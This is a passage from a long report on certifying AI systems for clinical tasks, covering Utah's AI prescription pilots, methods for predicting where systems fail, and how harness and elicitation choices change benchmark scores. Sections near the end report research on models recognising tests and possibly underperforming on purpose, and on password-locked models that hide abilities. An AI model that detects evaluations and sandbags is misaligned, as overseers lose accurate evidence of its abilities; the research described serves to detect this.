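The office found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and another denying that the service created a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. These were sensible demands, but the office made them months after patients had started using the service.

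In response to the general concern, the office says that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription, that companies must carry insurance or insure themselves, and that patients keep every right to sue. It also tells the public that the licensing standards for those physicians are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, under which the state's licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a clinician who merely serves as the named prescriber, relies on the system and has no direct contact with the patient.

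An injured patient can therefore sue the company, but the physician whose name is on the bottle faces little risk of discipline from the licensing authority for that act. One argument for this is that a physician who never saw the request could hardly have prevented the mistake, and few would allow their names to be used if it could end their careers. But it also means that the physician's name adds less protection than it appears to, and most of the incentive for care has to come from lawsuits and the office's power to end the pilot.

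### First prescriptions for acne

Utah approved three more pilots in October 2026. They cover first prescriptions for acne, further refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla Health has the acne pilot, August AI the refill pilot, and Expect Fitness the therapy pilot. All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

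Nolla's system goes beyond renewal, since it decides whether a patient has acne, how severe it is and what to prescribe. The state kept the rest of its scope very small, allowing it to prescribe only mild topical treatments, such as tretinoin, and no tablets. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. A fixed rule can enforce the age limit, but the severity limit depends on the system's own grading.

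The review rules for these care pathway pilots are also stricter than the ones Doctronic started with.

| Stage | Doctronic | Legion Health | Care pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions per group | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two independent physicians |
| Needed to advance | No published number; the office's approval | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases |
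| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests; more than 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

The 95% requirement is lower than Legion's, but the ban on missed hard stops may matter more. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must end the automated process. A company can disagree with its reviewers about the strength of a cream and still advance, but not if its system has prescribed to a patient it should have refused. The separate error limits on the clinic's refill certificate serve the same purpose.

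The newer rules also return the system to full physician review after a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure, each of which must be reported to the state within 24 hours. Doctronic's original agreement relied on monthly reports and the office's power to demand a plan or end the pilot. An automatic return to review is easier to use than termination because it protects patients without closing the service.

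Some of the other changes seem to reflect lessons from Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm and requires it to submit its terms of service before launch. Nolla's 12 months begin when the service becomes available, whereas Doctronic's began at signature and partly ran out before the public announcement. Nolla must also give data to outside auditors the office has vetted.

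Outside evaluation of Doctronic itself started later. The slides for the medical board describe an independent evaluation as "initiated" and list outside validation of the company's reported data among the improvements to the pilot. The October launch also included outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back. The agreement rates will remain mostly self-reported by Doctronic until outside evaluators have checked a sample of the renewals themselves.

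Utah's programme has widened within a year from renewing old prescriptions to writing new ones. Doctronic's results did not justify the wider scope for Nolla's system, because the two companies have different products and good renewals by one are almost no evidence about acne prescriptions by the other. The state carried over only its own experience of where an agreement needs numbers and which terms of service to read first. That experience will soon face a harder test, since the office told the medical board that it had about 40 more proposals to evaluate and asked for help.

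## Can a deployer predict where the system will fail?

Utah took flecainide off Doctronic's list because experts could tell from the drug's name that renewing it was risky. But a deployer also needs to know which cases the system will get wrong, and these may involve drugs that no pharmacist worries about.

If the clinic knew that all 200 of its system's yearly errors would fall among 1,000 messages of a recognisable kind, it could send those to the staff and let the system answer the other 9,000 without review. Per-task certification would then be very safe and take little staff time. If the errors were scattered at random, handing any 1,000 messages to the staff would prevent only about 20 errors. Prunty and colleagues point out that a deployer that can't predict failures must either have people review everything, which gives up much of the saving, or accept a risk it doesn't understand.

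Whole-role certification looks best when failures are unpredictable, because the clinic can still compare the system's total failures with the staff's. Staged entrustment works best when reviewers can find a pattern in the errors. Without a pattern, they learn only the average error rate and have no reason to relax review for one kind of message before another.

### A bridge with uneven spans

Gans offers a simple economic model of why failures are hard to foresee. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the right answer at scattered points on the line. Between these points, it estimates by drawing a straight line from one right answer to the next. The true answers vary unpredictably between the points (Gans models them as Brownian motion), so the estimate gets worse the further a task is from the nearest point.

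In a gap of length X, a task at distance d from one end has an expected squared error of

d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at both ends of the gap, peaks at X/4 in the middle, and averages X/6 over the whole gap. A longer gap therefore has larger errors, and it also contains more tasks.

Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge. The known points are pylons, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. The spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, so an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends only 2 of every 10 metres on a short span. The average span under the walker's feet is

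0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A walker who accepts an average of up to 6 metres would cross on the strength of the engineer's figure, but should refuse.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox, and it holds for any mixture of gaps. A task that lands at random on the line is more likely to land in a long gap, in proportion to its length. The average gap that users experience is therefore

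(average of X²) / (average of X) = (average of X) × (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. On the bridge, the squares are 4 and 64, which average 34, and 34/5 = 6.8. If all the gaps were equal, CV would be zero and the two averages would agree. If the known points fall completely at random, CV is 1, and users experience gaps twice as long as the simple average.

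Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is now much better, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the 4-metre spans.

The paradox also gives developers a poor incentive. A new pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span reduces the walker's average error 16 times as much as one in the middle of a 2-metre span, but a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that counts every span once would give the developer the same credit for either.

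### Does the paradox apply to the clinic?

The engineer's figure is misleading because it counts each span once. An engineer who picked random spots on the bridge and measured the span at each would get 6.8 metres, the same as the walker. Gans therefore recommends drawing test cases in proportion to how often users bring each task. The clinic can do this by testing the system on a random sample of its own messages.

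In the model, tasks also arrive evenly along the line, so users often meet the weak regions, but this isn't true of messages at the clinic's desk. A benchmark with equal numbers of all four kinds of message would give the clinic's system (99.5 + 99 + 97 + 80)/4 = 93.9%, well below the 98% it scores on real traffic, because the hardest messages are the rarest. A vendor's benchmark can therefore overstate or understate how well a system will do in use.

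Sampling in proportion to use corrects the average, but the clinic still doesn't know where the long gaps are. Suppose a deployer on Gans's bridge can tolerate an error of 1, the average for a 6-metre span. If it doesn't know where the gaps are, it should reject the system, because the average error is 6.8/6 = 1.13. If it does know, it can hand over every task in the short gaps and every task within 1.17 metres of either end of a long gap, which together make up 43% of all tasks.

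Gans also considers how quickly users could learn this by checking answers, and finds that it depends on how many ways tasks can differ. Under one plausible assumption about how smoothly reliability varies, his formulas imply that halving the upper limit on users' uncertainty takes about four times as many checks if tasks differ in three ways, and about 16 times as many if they differ in nine. Requests to renew an existing prescription vary mainly in drug, dose and patient. Messages about feeling unwell can vary in far more ways, so the clinic could learn where the system is reliable on renewals long before it learned the same about messages describing symptoms.

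Caution can also stop users from learning about the system. If they avoid a kind of task, they collect no evidence about it, so they may keep avoiding it after an update has made the system reliable there. Gans assumes that updates never make anything worse, which is too optimistic. The clinic could avoid both problems by having each new version draft replies to the messages it is not allowed to answer, and comparing those drafts with the nurse's replies.

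Gans does not test this theoretical model on any real system. It assumes that the system makes the best possible estimate between known points, which real models often fail to do. Still, it shows that a deployer could know a system's average performance exactly and have good reason to reject it because they don't know where it will fail.

### How people guess

Most deployers have no such map, so they try a system out and form an impression. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, treat this habit as a reason to measure how people generalise. They point out that a better model can do worse in use if people trust it with the wrong questions. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and everyone realises this. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is normally easier.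 The second model is at least as good on every question, but people who see it solve the multivariable problems will trust it with single-variable ones too, so it will make more mistakes than the first.

In the study, people online estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and said whether they wanted to change their estimate. This produced 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, the changes followed consistent patterns, and a small language model trained on their answers could predict fairly well which pairs would change someone's mind.

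Vafa and colleagues used that small model to predict people's expectations and compared these predictions with the results of eight language models. When misplaced trust and misplaced doubt counted equally, GPT-4 matched the predicted expectations best, scoring 0.569. When stakes were high enough that a person would want 99% confidence before using an answer, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

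That difference is tiny and comes from a simulation of human beliefs on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence that more capable models mislead people more. The models are also long out of date. GPT-4's clear lead disappeared once mistakes were heavily penalized, which is the more useful result.

Some wrong predictions are understandable. People who saw Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly work out a quantity in an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got a sum wrong. A clinic's staff would see hundreds of a system's replies before deciding, so they should predict its failures better than people who saw only one. But if people generalise in similar ways, two managers who agree about where a system is safe may be making the same mistake, as many of the consultants using GPT-4 did.

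### Rating a question before the system answers it

A better approach is to measure how hard each case is in ways that affect an AI system's performance. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADeLe, a method that does this for written questions.

The researchers wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of a question. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and picking out relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, and each step up is meant to make success about ten times rarer among people. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five of the researchers also rated a sample, and their agreed ratings matched GPT-4o's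 well.

Fifteen language models then answered the questions, which showed how each model's success rate fell as the demands rose. A model has an ability of 4 on a scale if it gets about half the questions at level 4 right.

These profiles explain some results that otherwise look contradictory. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 2 and 1 of those abilities, and 13.3% on olympiad problems that demand levels around 4 and 5. Both sets of problems are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so a certificate for it could rest on either score.

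A benchmark's name can also be misleading. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculations, but Zhou and colleagues found that it largely tests whether a model can scan all the information in the question. A hospital might certify a system to calculate doses because it scored well on MedCalcBench, even though the score mostly reflected careful reading.

The researchers trained a separate program for each model to estimate the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. The program receives only the question's ratings, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. Its estimates should be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives a 90% chance of being right turn out right. It must also tell successes from failures. The clinic could be perfectly calibrated by predicting a 98% chance of success for every message, but this would not help it decide which messages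 to send to the nurse.

The usual measure of the second ability is AUROC, the chance that the program rates a question the model will get right as safer than one the model will get wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

The table below shows the results for three kinds of question. The last column uses them to estimate how many of the clinic system's 200 yearly errors would be among the 1,000 messages the program rated riskiest. These estimates assume that the ratings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

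| Questions | AUROC | Average calibration error | Clinic errors caught, of 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From tasks used in training the program | 0.84 | 1 point | about 105 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points | about 95 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points | about 70 |
| Any, by random choice | 0.50 | | 20 |

Even on new benchmarks, the program would catch more than three times as many errors as random review, so it is a good way to decide which replies a nurse should check first. But the clinic would still send out about 130 wrong replies a year among the messages the program classed as safer, so the program would not justify leaving those unchecked. A rule that reliably sent all 500 urgent reports to the nurse would remove 100 errors from the system's work and send the nurse half as many messages as the program would.

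The method's advantage over simpler ones is modest on new tasks. A language model trained to predict success directly from the text of each question reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the ratings. The ratings held up better on new benchmarks and were better calibrated. They also provide a reason for each prediction, which would help a clinic write a rule that a certificate can include, such as "No messages that require weighing several drugs against each other."

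Because the ratings depend only on the question, a deployer can use them before the system answers. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) trains predictors on the same kind of ratings to estimate the risk of failure in advance. A clinic could send a message straight to the nurse when the estimated risk is high.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to a clinic. Zhou and colleagues chose questions with clear right answers, and many patient messages have none. All the questions were text, and very few reached level 5. The best model, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly, so today's systems would need a much harder set. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, with an AUROC of 0.88, and the small models were less predictable. Failures may therefore become easier to predict as models improve, but 15 old models are not enough evidence to count on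 it.

### From a capability profile to a job

A deployer usually has a job to fill but no list of rated questions. Prunty and colleagues adapted ADeLe for this situation. They profile AI systems and jobs using the same set of capabilities, then compare the two.

The researchers began with 18 basic capabilities that most work relies on, such as working memory, planning, language and understanding other people's feelings. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much of each capability every test question required, on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from 22 existing benchmarks, and 19,535 of the 19,576 remained after the researchers removed invalid ratings.

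The researchers dropped two capabilities because the two raters could not agree on them: attention and inhibitory control, which includes ignoring distractions, and prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. A clinic that used these profiles would learn nothing about either, though both matter at a message desk, where someone may have to notice the one worrying line in a long message or follow up on a test next week.

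Hard questions usually demand several of the remaining 16 capabilities at once, so demands for them tended to rise together. The researchers merged capabilities with similar patterns of demand, which left eight.

For each capability that a question requires, they calculate a margin:

margin = capability − demand

A positive margin means that the system has more than enough of the capability, and a negative one means that it falls short. Most questions require several capabilities, so the method has to combine the margins. Averaging them would let a strength make up for a weakness. Taking only the lowest would treat the weakest capability as a bottleneck. The researchers use a "soft minimum", which lies between the two:

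combined margin = α − (1/τ) × log[average of e^(−τ × margin)]

Here α is a baseline shared by all the systems, and τ controls how much the weakest capability matters. The formula gives the average margin when τ is close to zero and the lowest margin when τ is very large. A standard curve then turns the combined margin into a chance of success, which is 50% when the combined margin is zero.

Suppose a patient's message requires the system to understand the wording, recall a drug's side effects and plan what should happen next. The system exceeds the first two demands by 3 levels each but falls 2 levels short on planning. With α at zero, the three ways of combining these margins give very different predictions.

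| Rule | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average | 1.33 | 79% |
| Soft minimum with τ = 1 | −0.91 | 29% |
| Weakest capability only | −2.00 | 12% |

The clinic would want to know which rule is right for its own messages. Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 because it worked best in a simulation. They created 20 imaginary systems with known capabilities, generated answers for them, and checked whether the method could recover the capabilities from the answers. At τ = 1, the correlation between the true and recovered values averaged 0.84 and was 0.76 for the worst of the eight capabilities.

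The method needed the shared baseline α. When each imaginary system had its own baseline, the method could recover which of a system's capabilities were stronger, but not how capable the system was overall. It correctly identified which system suited a task better only 53% of the time, compared with 90% with a shared baseline.

But the simulation used the same formula to generate the answers and to interpret them, so it shows only that the method can recover a profile if the formula is true. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show whether real systems succeed and fail in this way. In the example above, the choice between 79% and 29% therefore depends on what was convenient to estimate, and a clinic would have to check it against real replies.

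### What the profiles found

Prunty and colleagues profiled three Google Gemini models and three OpenAI models, none of them among the strongest available today. All six were best at factual knowledge, language and social understanding. They were weakest at planning, reasoning about how to use things, and tracking objects that are out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, stood out from the others in planning, but the models differed much less in knowledge and language.

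Raw scores would have hidden most of this. Across the six systems, average accuracy was 59% on questions that required factual knowledge and 57% on questions that required planning, because nearly every question required both. The estimated capabilities were 5.6 for factual knowledge and 2.0 for planning. However, these estimates depend on statistics to separate abilities that the questions rarely test alone. The method was least able to separate the three weakest capabilities from the others, so a deployer should treat the exact values with caution.

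For the jobs, the researchers surveyed 539 workers and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Each worker chose the five activities most important to their job from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and building rapport. For each chosen activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. The suitability score is the average of a system's capabilities, weighted by those points.

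The researchers say that the score is not a probability of success. Workers rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. A receptionist and a hospital's chief of surgery might both give planning 30 points out of 100, though the chief's job requires far more of it. The clinic can treat a high score as a sign that a system is a promising candidate for a trial, but cannot infer from it that the system will handle 97% of laboratory results correctly.

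A system's scores also vary little from task to task. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and its scores fell within a narrow range. Workers gave most of their points to the same few capabilities whatever the activity, so the ranking of the systems hardly changed. A clinic could use the scores to choose between vendors, but they would be much less useful for deciding which tasks to forbid.

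A deeper problem is that people are bad at noticing the abilities they use automatically, which is probably why few workers gave points to keeping track of unseen objects, spatial reasoning or knowing the limits of their own knowledge. A deployer cannot take these basic abilities for granted in AI. The researchers propose that experts instead rate how much of each capability actual pieces of work demand, as ADeLe does for questions. The clinic could start by rating a few hundred old messages this way, then compare the predictions with the replies the system drafts.

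### Finding failure pockets in the errors

All these methods predict failure from some theory of what makes a case hard. A deployer can also start from the errors and look for what they have in common.

The classic example comes from medical imaging, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020). Hidden stratification means that a category such as "collapsed lung" contains unlabelled groups on which software performs very differently. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs in the paper's test set came from patients who already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The software had an AUROC of 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on the untreated patients, who were the ones who needed the diagnosis.

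The same researchers described three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the groups that might matter and label them before testing. Reviewers can read the errors and look for a pattern. An algorithm can group similar cases and report the groups with many errors. Only the last two methods can find groups that nobody thought of beforehand.

Later algorithms added descriptions in ordinary language. Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, groups images by their content and by the software's mistakes, then suggests a phrase for each group. The researchers tested it in 1,235 settings that they knew contained a pocket, and it found the pocket in 36% of them, which was better than earlier methods. A clinic today could have a language model read all 200 wrong replies and propose explanations, which would be quicker than asking a nurse and might suggest patterns she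 would miss.

Any search of this kind will also find apparent pockets that are due to chance. Suppose the system had the same 2% chance of error on every message, and the clinic sorted its 10,000 messages into 200 groups of 50. Three or four of the groups would have an error rate of 8% or more by luck alone, and someone could probably think of a reason for each. The clinic should treat a suspected pocket as a guess and test the system on new messages of the same kind. A small pocket may also not show up in the errors, because a test can easily contain too few cases of it.

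If a pocket is real, the clinic must still recognise its messages when they arrive, even those from patients who play down their symptoms. Some of these patients show it with phrases such as "sorry to bother you, it's probably nothing". The clinic could write a new scale for understatement, have a language model rate every message on it, and send the high-scoring messages to the nurse. This would catch some patients whom a rule about urgent reports misses.

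Other patients write only that they have been a bit tired this week. Some of them are having a heart attack and most are not, but no predictor can separate them because their messages don't contain the information needed to tell them apart. If the clinic asks every patient who reports tiredness about chest discomfort and breathlessness, some of the dangerous cases will become recognisable, and everyone else will get one extra message.

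## Does the test show how the deployed system will perform?

If the clinic starts asking patients who report tiredness about chest discomfort, its system will handle urgent messages better, even though the model hasn't changed. Any earlier score then comes from a system the clinic no longer runs. The same problem arises when a vendor tests a model with one set of instructions and tools and the clinic uses it with another.

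Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get a system to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists common techniques, such as prompting the model to break a problem into parts, connecting it to the internet or a programming tool, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies debate. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would have.

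### Testing for danger and testing for work

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. This is the main error to worry about when testing whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a hospital's network, because a criminal who later finds a better prompt will get more out of the model than the testers did. Testers therefore look for the best performance anyone can get from the model.

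Testers can't be sure they have found a model's full ability, because nobody knows in advance what it can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) got around this by training models to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. Because the researchers knew the ability was there, they could check whether a given technique recovered it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared techniques on new models of this kind and found that fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. A tester who can only write prompts may therefore miss abilities that further training would reveal. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have also found unsuspected abilities in models outside the laboratory, sometimes long after release.

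A clinic certifying a system for work should worry more about elicitation that is too strong. Suppose a vendor's system gets 90% of replies right. The vendor generates three replies to each message, and an expert picks the best. If the system's mistakes were unrelated from one attempt to the next, at least one of the three would be right in

1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%

of cases. Real attempts share many of their mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller, but the vendor could still honestly report a score well above 90%. The clinic has no expert to choose among three replies. It would send the first one, and 10% of those would be wrong.

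METR (2024) suggested that its elicitation guidelines could help with any evaluation that depends on what a model can do, but a clinic would have to handle some failures differently. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities often set aside "spurious" failures, such as those caused by a broken tool, because a determined user would repair the tool. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that this can overstate a model's abilities if some of those failures were real. The clinic should count all of them, because if the connection to the pharmacy fails during the trial, the patient goes without tablets however capable the model is. The clinic can repair the connection and test again, but the first failure should stay in the count.

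The clinic does need strong elicitation when it tests for actions the certificate forbids. If the system is not allowed to renew lithium prescriptions, polite requests are a poor test. The testers should plead, lie about the dose and try again the next day, since a desperate patient might do all three.

### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, is the clearest current example of how much the setup matters. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

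ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions of the harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and keeps. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise the history when it gets too long.

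*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one. Other models show similar gaps.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result with each | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
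| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributes the lower score to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score nearly tripled and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

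The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's response that a common setup without special settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since begun publishing both scores. That seems right, because a buyer comparing models and a developer building a product need different information. The clinic needs a third score, because it will run the model in a health company's software, which matches neither harness.

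The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. A model can't play a game without a harness to show it the board and pass on its moves. The 62.7% also came from a harness, so neither figure is the score of the model alone.

The choice of harness can also change which model scores highest. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. ARC Prize's *Results* gives each model a single ARC-AGI-3 score without naming the harness, and on those scores GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.7%. The page also shows OpenAI's models rising from 7.8% in July to 99.95% in September, but the July score came from the standard harness and the September score from the adapted one. With the standard harness in both months, the rise was still large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

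The gaps at the clinic will probably be smaller than these. The standard harness lowers models' performance by making them forget, and a game may take hundreds of moves. A refill request may need only one reply, so there is less to forget. Memory matters more when the system asks a patient three follow-up questions or checks on them a week later.

Even a perfect score with the developer's preferred setup is little evidence of how a system will perform on other work. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53 on an index of coding tasks, the same as its predecessor. Users complained that it got stuck in loops and interrupted long tasks to ask strange questions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback and thinks the model solves extremely hard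 problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. People with complaints are more likely to post, so this feedback is weak evidence of how often the model fails. Mowshowitz also quotes an analysis that credits the model's gains on healthcare and insurance tasks partly to its habit of asking for permission before acting. A clinic might want the certificate to record that habit, even though a programmer might find it infuriating.

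### Certifying the whole system

ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that it would be unsafe for a clinic to test the parts of a system separately and infer how they will perform together. The tester could choose how much the model reasoned before acting.

| Amount of reasoning | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
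| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, lowering the reasoning setting from maximum to low would cut the score by 45 points. It wouldn't save money either, because the run at the low setting cost about $38,000, compared with about $26,000 at maximum. A little reasoning was also worse than none. An engineer who saw only the last column would conclude that the amount of reasoning hardly matters and might turn it down to save money.

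The clinic should therefore certify the full system that will answer its patients. That system includes the model, instructions and connected software already listed on the refill certificate, as well as the settings, the way the software stores earlier messages, and retrieval, the step in which the system looks up records or documents before it answers. If someone at the clinic replaces the refill policy in the shared folder with an old draft, the system may start giving different answers even though the vendor has changed nothing.

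The deployed system also includes any person who reviews the AI's output. If 3% of the AI's draft replies are wrong and a pharmacist catches two-thirds of the errors, 1% of the replies patients receive are wrong. That rate holds only while the pharmacist keeps checking the drafts.

Vendors can reasonably object that they sell to hundreds of clinics and can't test every combination. They don't need to if each clinic treats the vendor's results as supplementary evidence, as hospitals do with a surgeon's record at other hospitals, and perhaps as a guide to the best performance it can expect.

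### How much the wording matters

The AI Security Institute warns that elicitation methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found a measurable case of this in *EvalDetectBench*, which studies whether models can recognise tests. They showed each model a conversation transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They had 20 ways of asking and searched for the combination that worked best with each model.

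A combination that earlier researchers had chosen using GPT-4.1 worked well with some models and badly with others, lowering AUROC by up to 0.08 (guessing scores 0.5). Some questions that worked well with one model were little better than guessing with another, and Li and colleagues could not predict which models' scores would fall.

A clinic that tests two vendors' models with the same instructions may favour the model those instructions happen to suit. A fairer test would give each vendor practice messages, let it write its own instructions, and compare the systems on messages neither vendor has seen.

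The clinic can't control how patients word their requests, so it has to test separately how the system handles different wordings. One patient asks for "chlorthalidone 25 mg, 90 days", another wants "more of my water pills", and a third makes her request after a paragraph about her sister's wedding. Suppose the clinic writes 100 requests in five ways each, and the system gets 15 of the 500 replies wrong, for an average score of 97%. If it fails on all five versions of three requests, the problem is probably the drug or the patient's circumstances. If it fails on one version each of 15 requests, the problem is probably the wording, and 15% of the requests have a version the system gets wrong.

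The format of the test also matters. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that multiple-choice questions are easy to score automatically but give a less complete picture of ability.

### Models that recognise tests

A system might also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 413 conversations from tests and 333 from real use. The models told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of the three big developers did better than that developer's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined also distinguished tests from real use. Tests may also be getting harder to disguise. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model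 Scale* (2026) found that larger models rely less on a test's format and more on its context, so changing the layout of an exam question may not be enough.

A model that can recognise a test when asked about it may not act on that knowledge. If it does, it might take more care during the test, or less because no real patient can come to harm. It could also underperform on purpose, which would make a test for dangerous abilities falsely reassuring.

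The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A clinic doesn't have to settle the question, but it should avoid giving the model obvious clues that it is being tested.

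A clinic can test a system more realistically than people who write benchmarks can, because it has real patient messages. It can run them through its own software while a nurse answers the patients, without sending the system's replies. The model then receives almost exactly what it would receive in use. A test is easier for the model to detect when the patients are invented and have tidy symptoms, or when the messages are real but "PATIENT_017" has replaced every name.

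Li and colleagues found that how much a conversation looked like a test depended on which model had written the original replies, even after the last several messages were regenerated. If the clinic tests a new system by having it continue conversations from its old system, the old replies may influence the result. It would be better to start each conversation from the patient's first message.

### A test protocol for the clinic

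The clinic should first freeze the configuration, so that nobody changes the model, instructions, tools or documents between the test and the launch. TecStudio reports, for example, that some people had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI changed it in the last days before its November launch, with no new tests in between. An OpenAI employee said this partly explained why early evaluations had differed from the public's reaction. If a vendor updates the model without notice, the clinic can't freeze it and so can't certify the product for unsupervised work.

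Next, the clinic should write down what it will measure and what counts as passing. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering such plans in advance and reporting the results. A dated page, also signed by the vendor, would probably be enough for the clinic. It should set a separate limit for each harm, as the refill certificate does.

The test cases should come from the clinic's own patients, and the developer should not see them beforehand. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the official test, both with the standard harness. The public games may be easier, but a developer can also tune a product to cases it has seen, even unintentionally. Withholding cases is difficult because testing a model on the vendor's servers sends the vendor every message. The contract should forbid the vendor to train on these messages, and the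 clinic should save some cases for a later test. The privacy rules for real messages also apply to the test messages.

The test should include the variations patients will produce, such as spelling mistakes, missing details and two requests in one message. It should also vary the context. A reply that is right when the medication list is up to date may be dangerous when the list is three months old, so some cases should have an outdated or incomplete record. Each kind of case should appear often enough, and be run enough times, to distinguish a real weakness from chance.

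Clinicians should grade at least a sample of the replies themselves. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A clinic that relies on one model to grade another could therefore certify a system that doesn't give users what they want.

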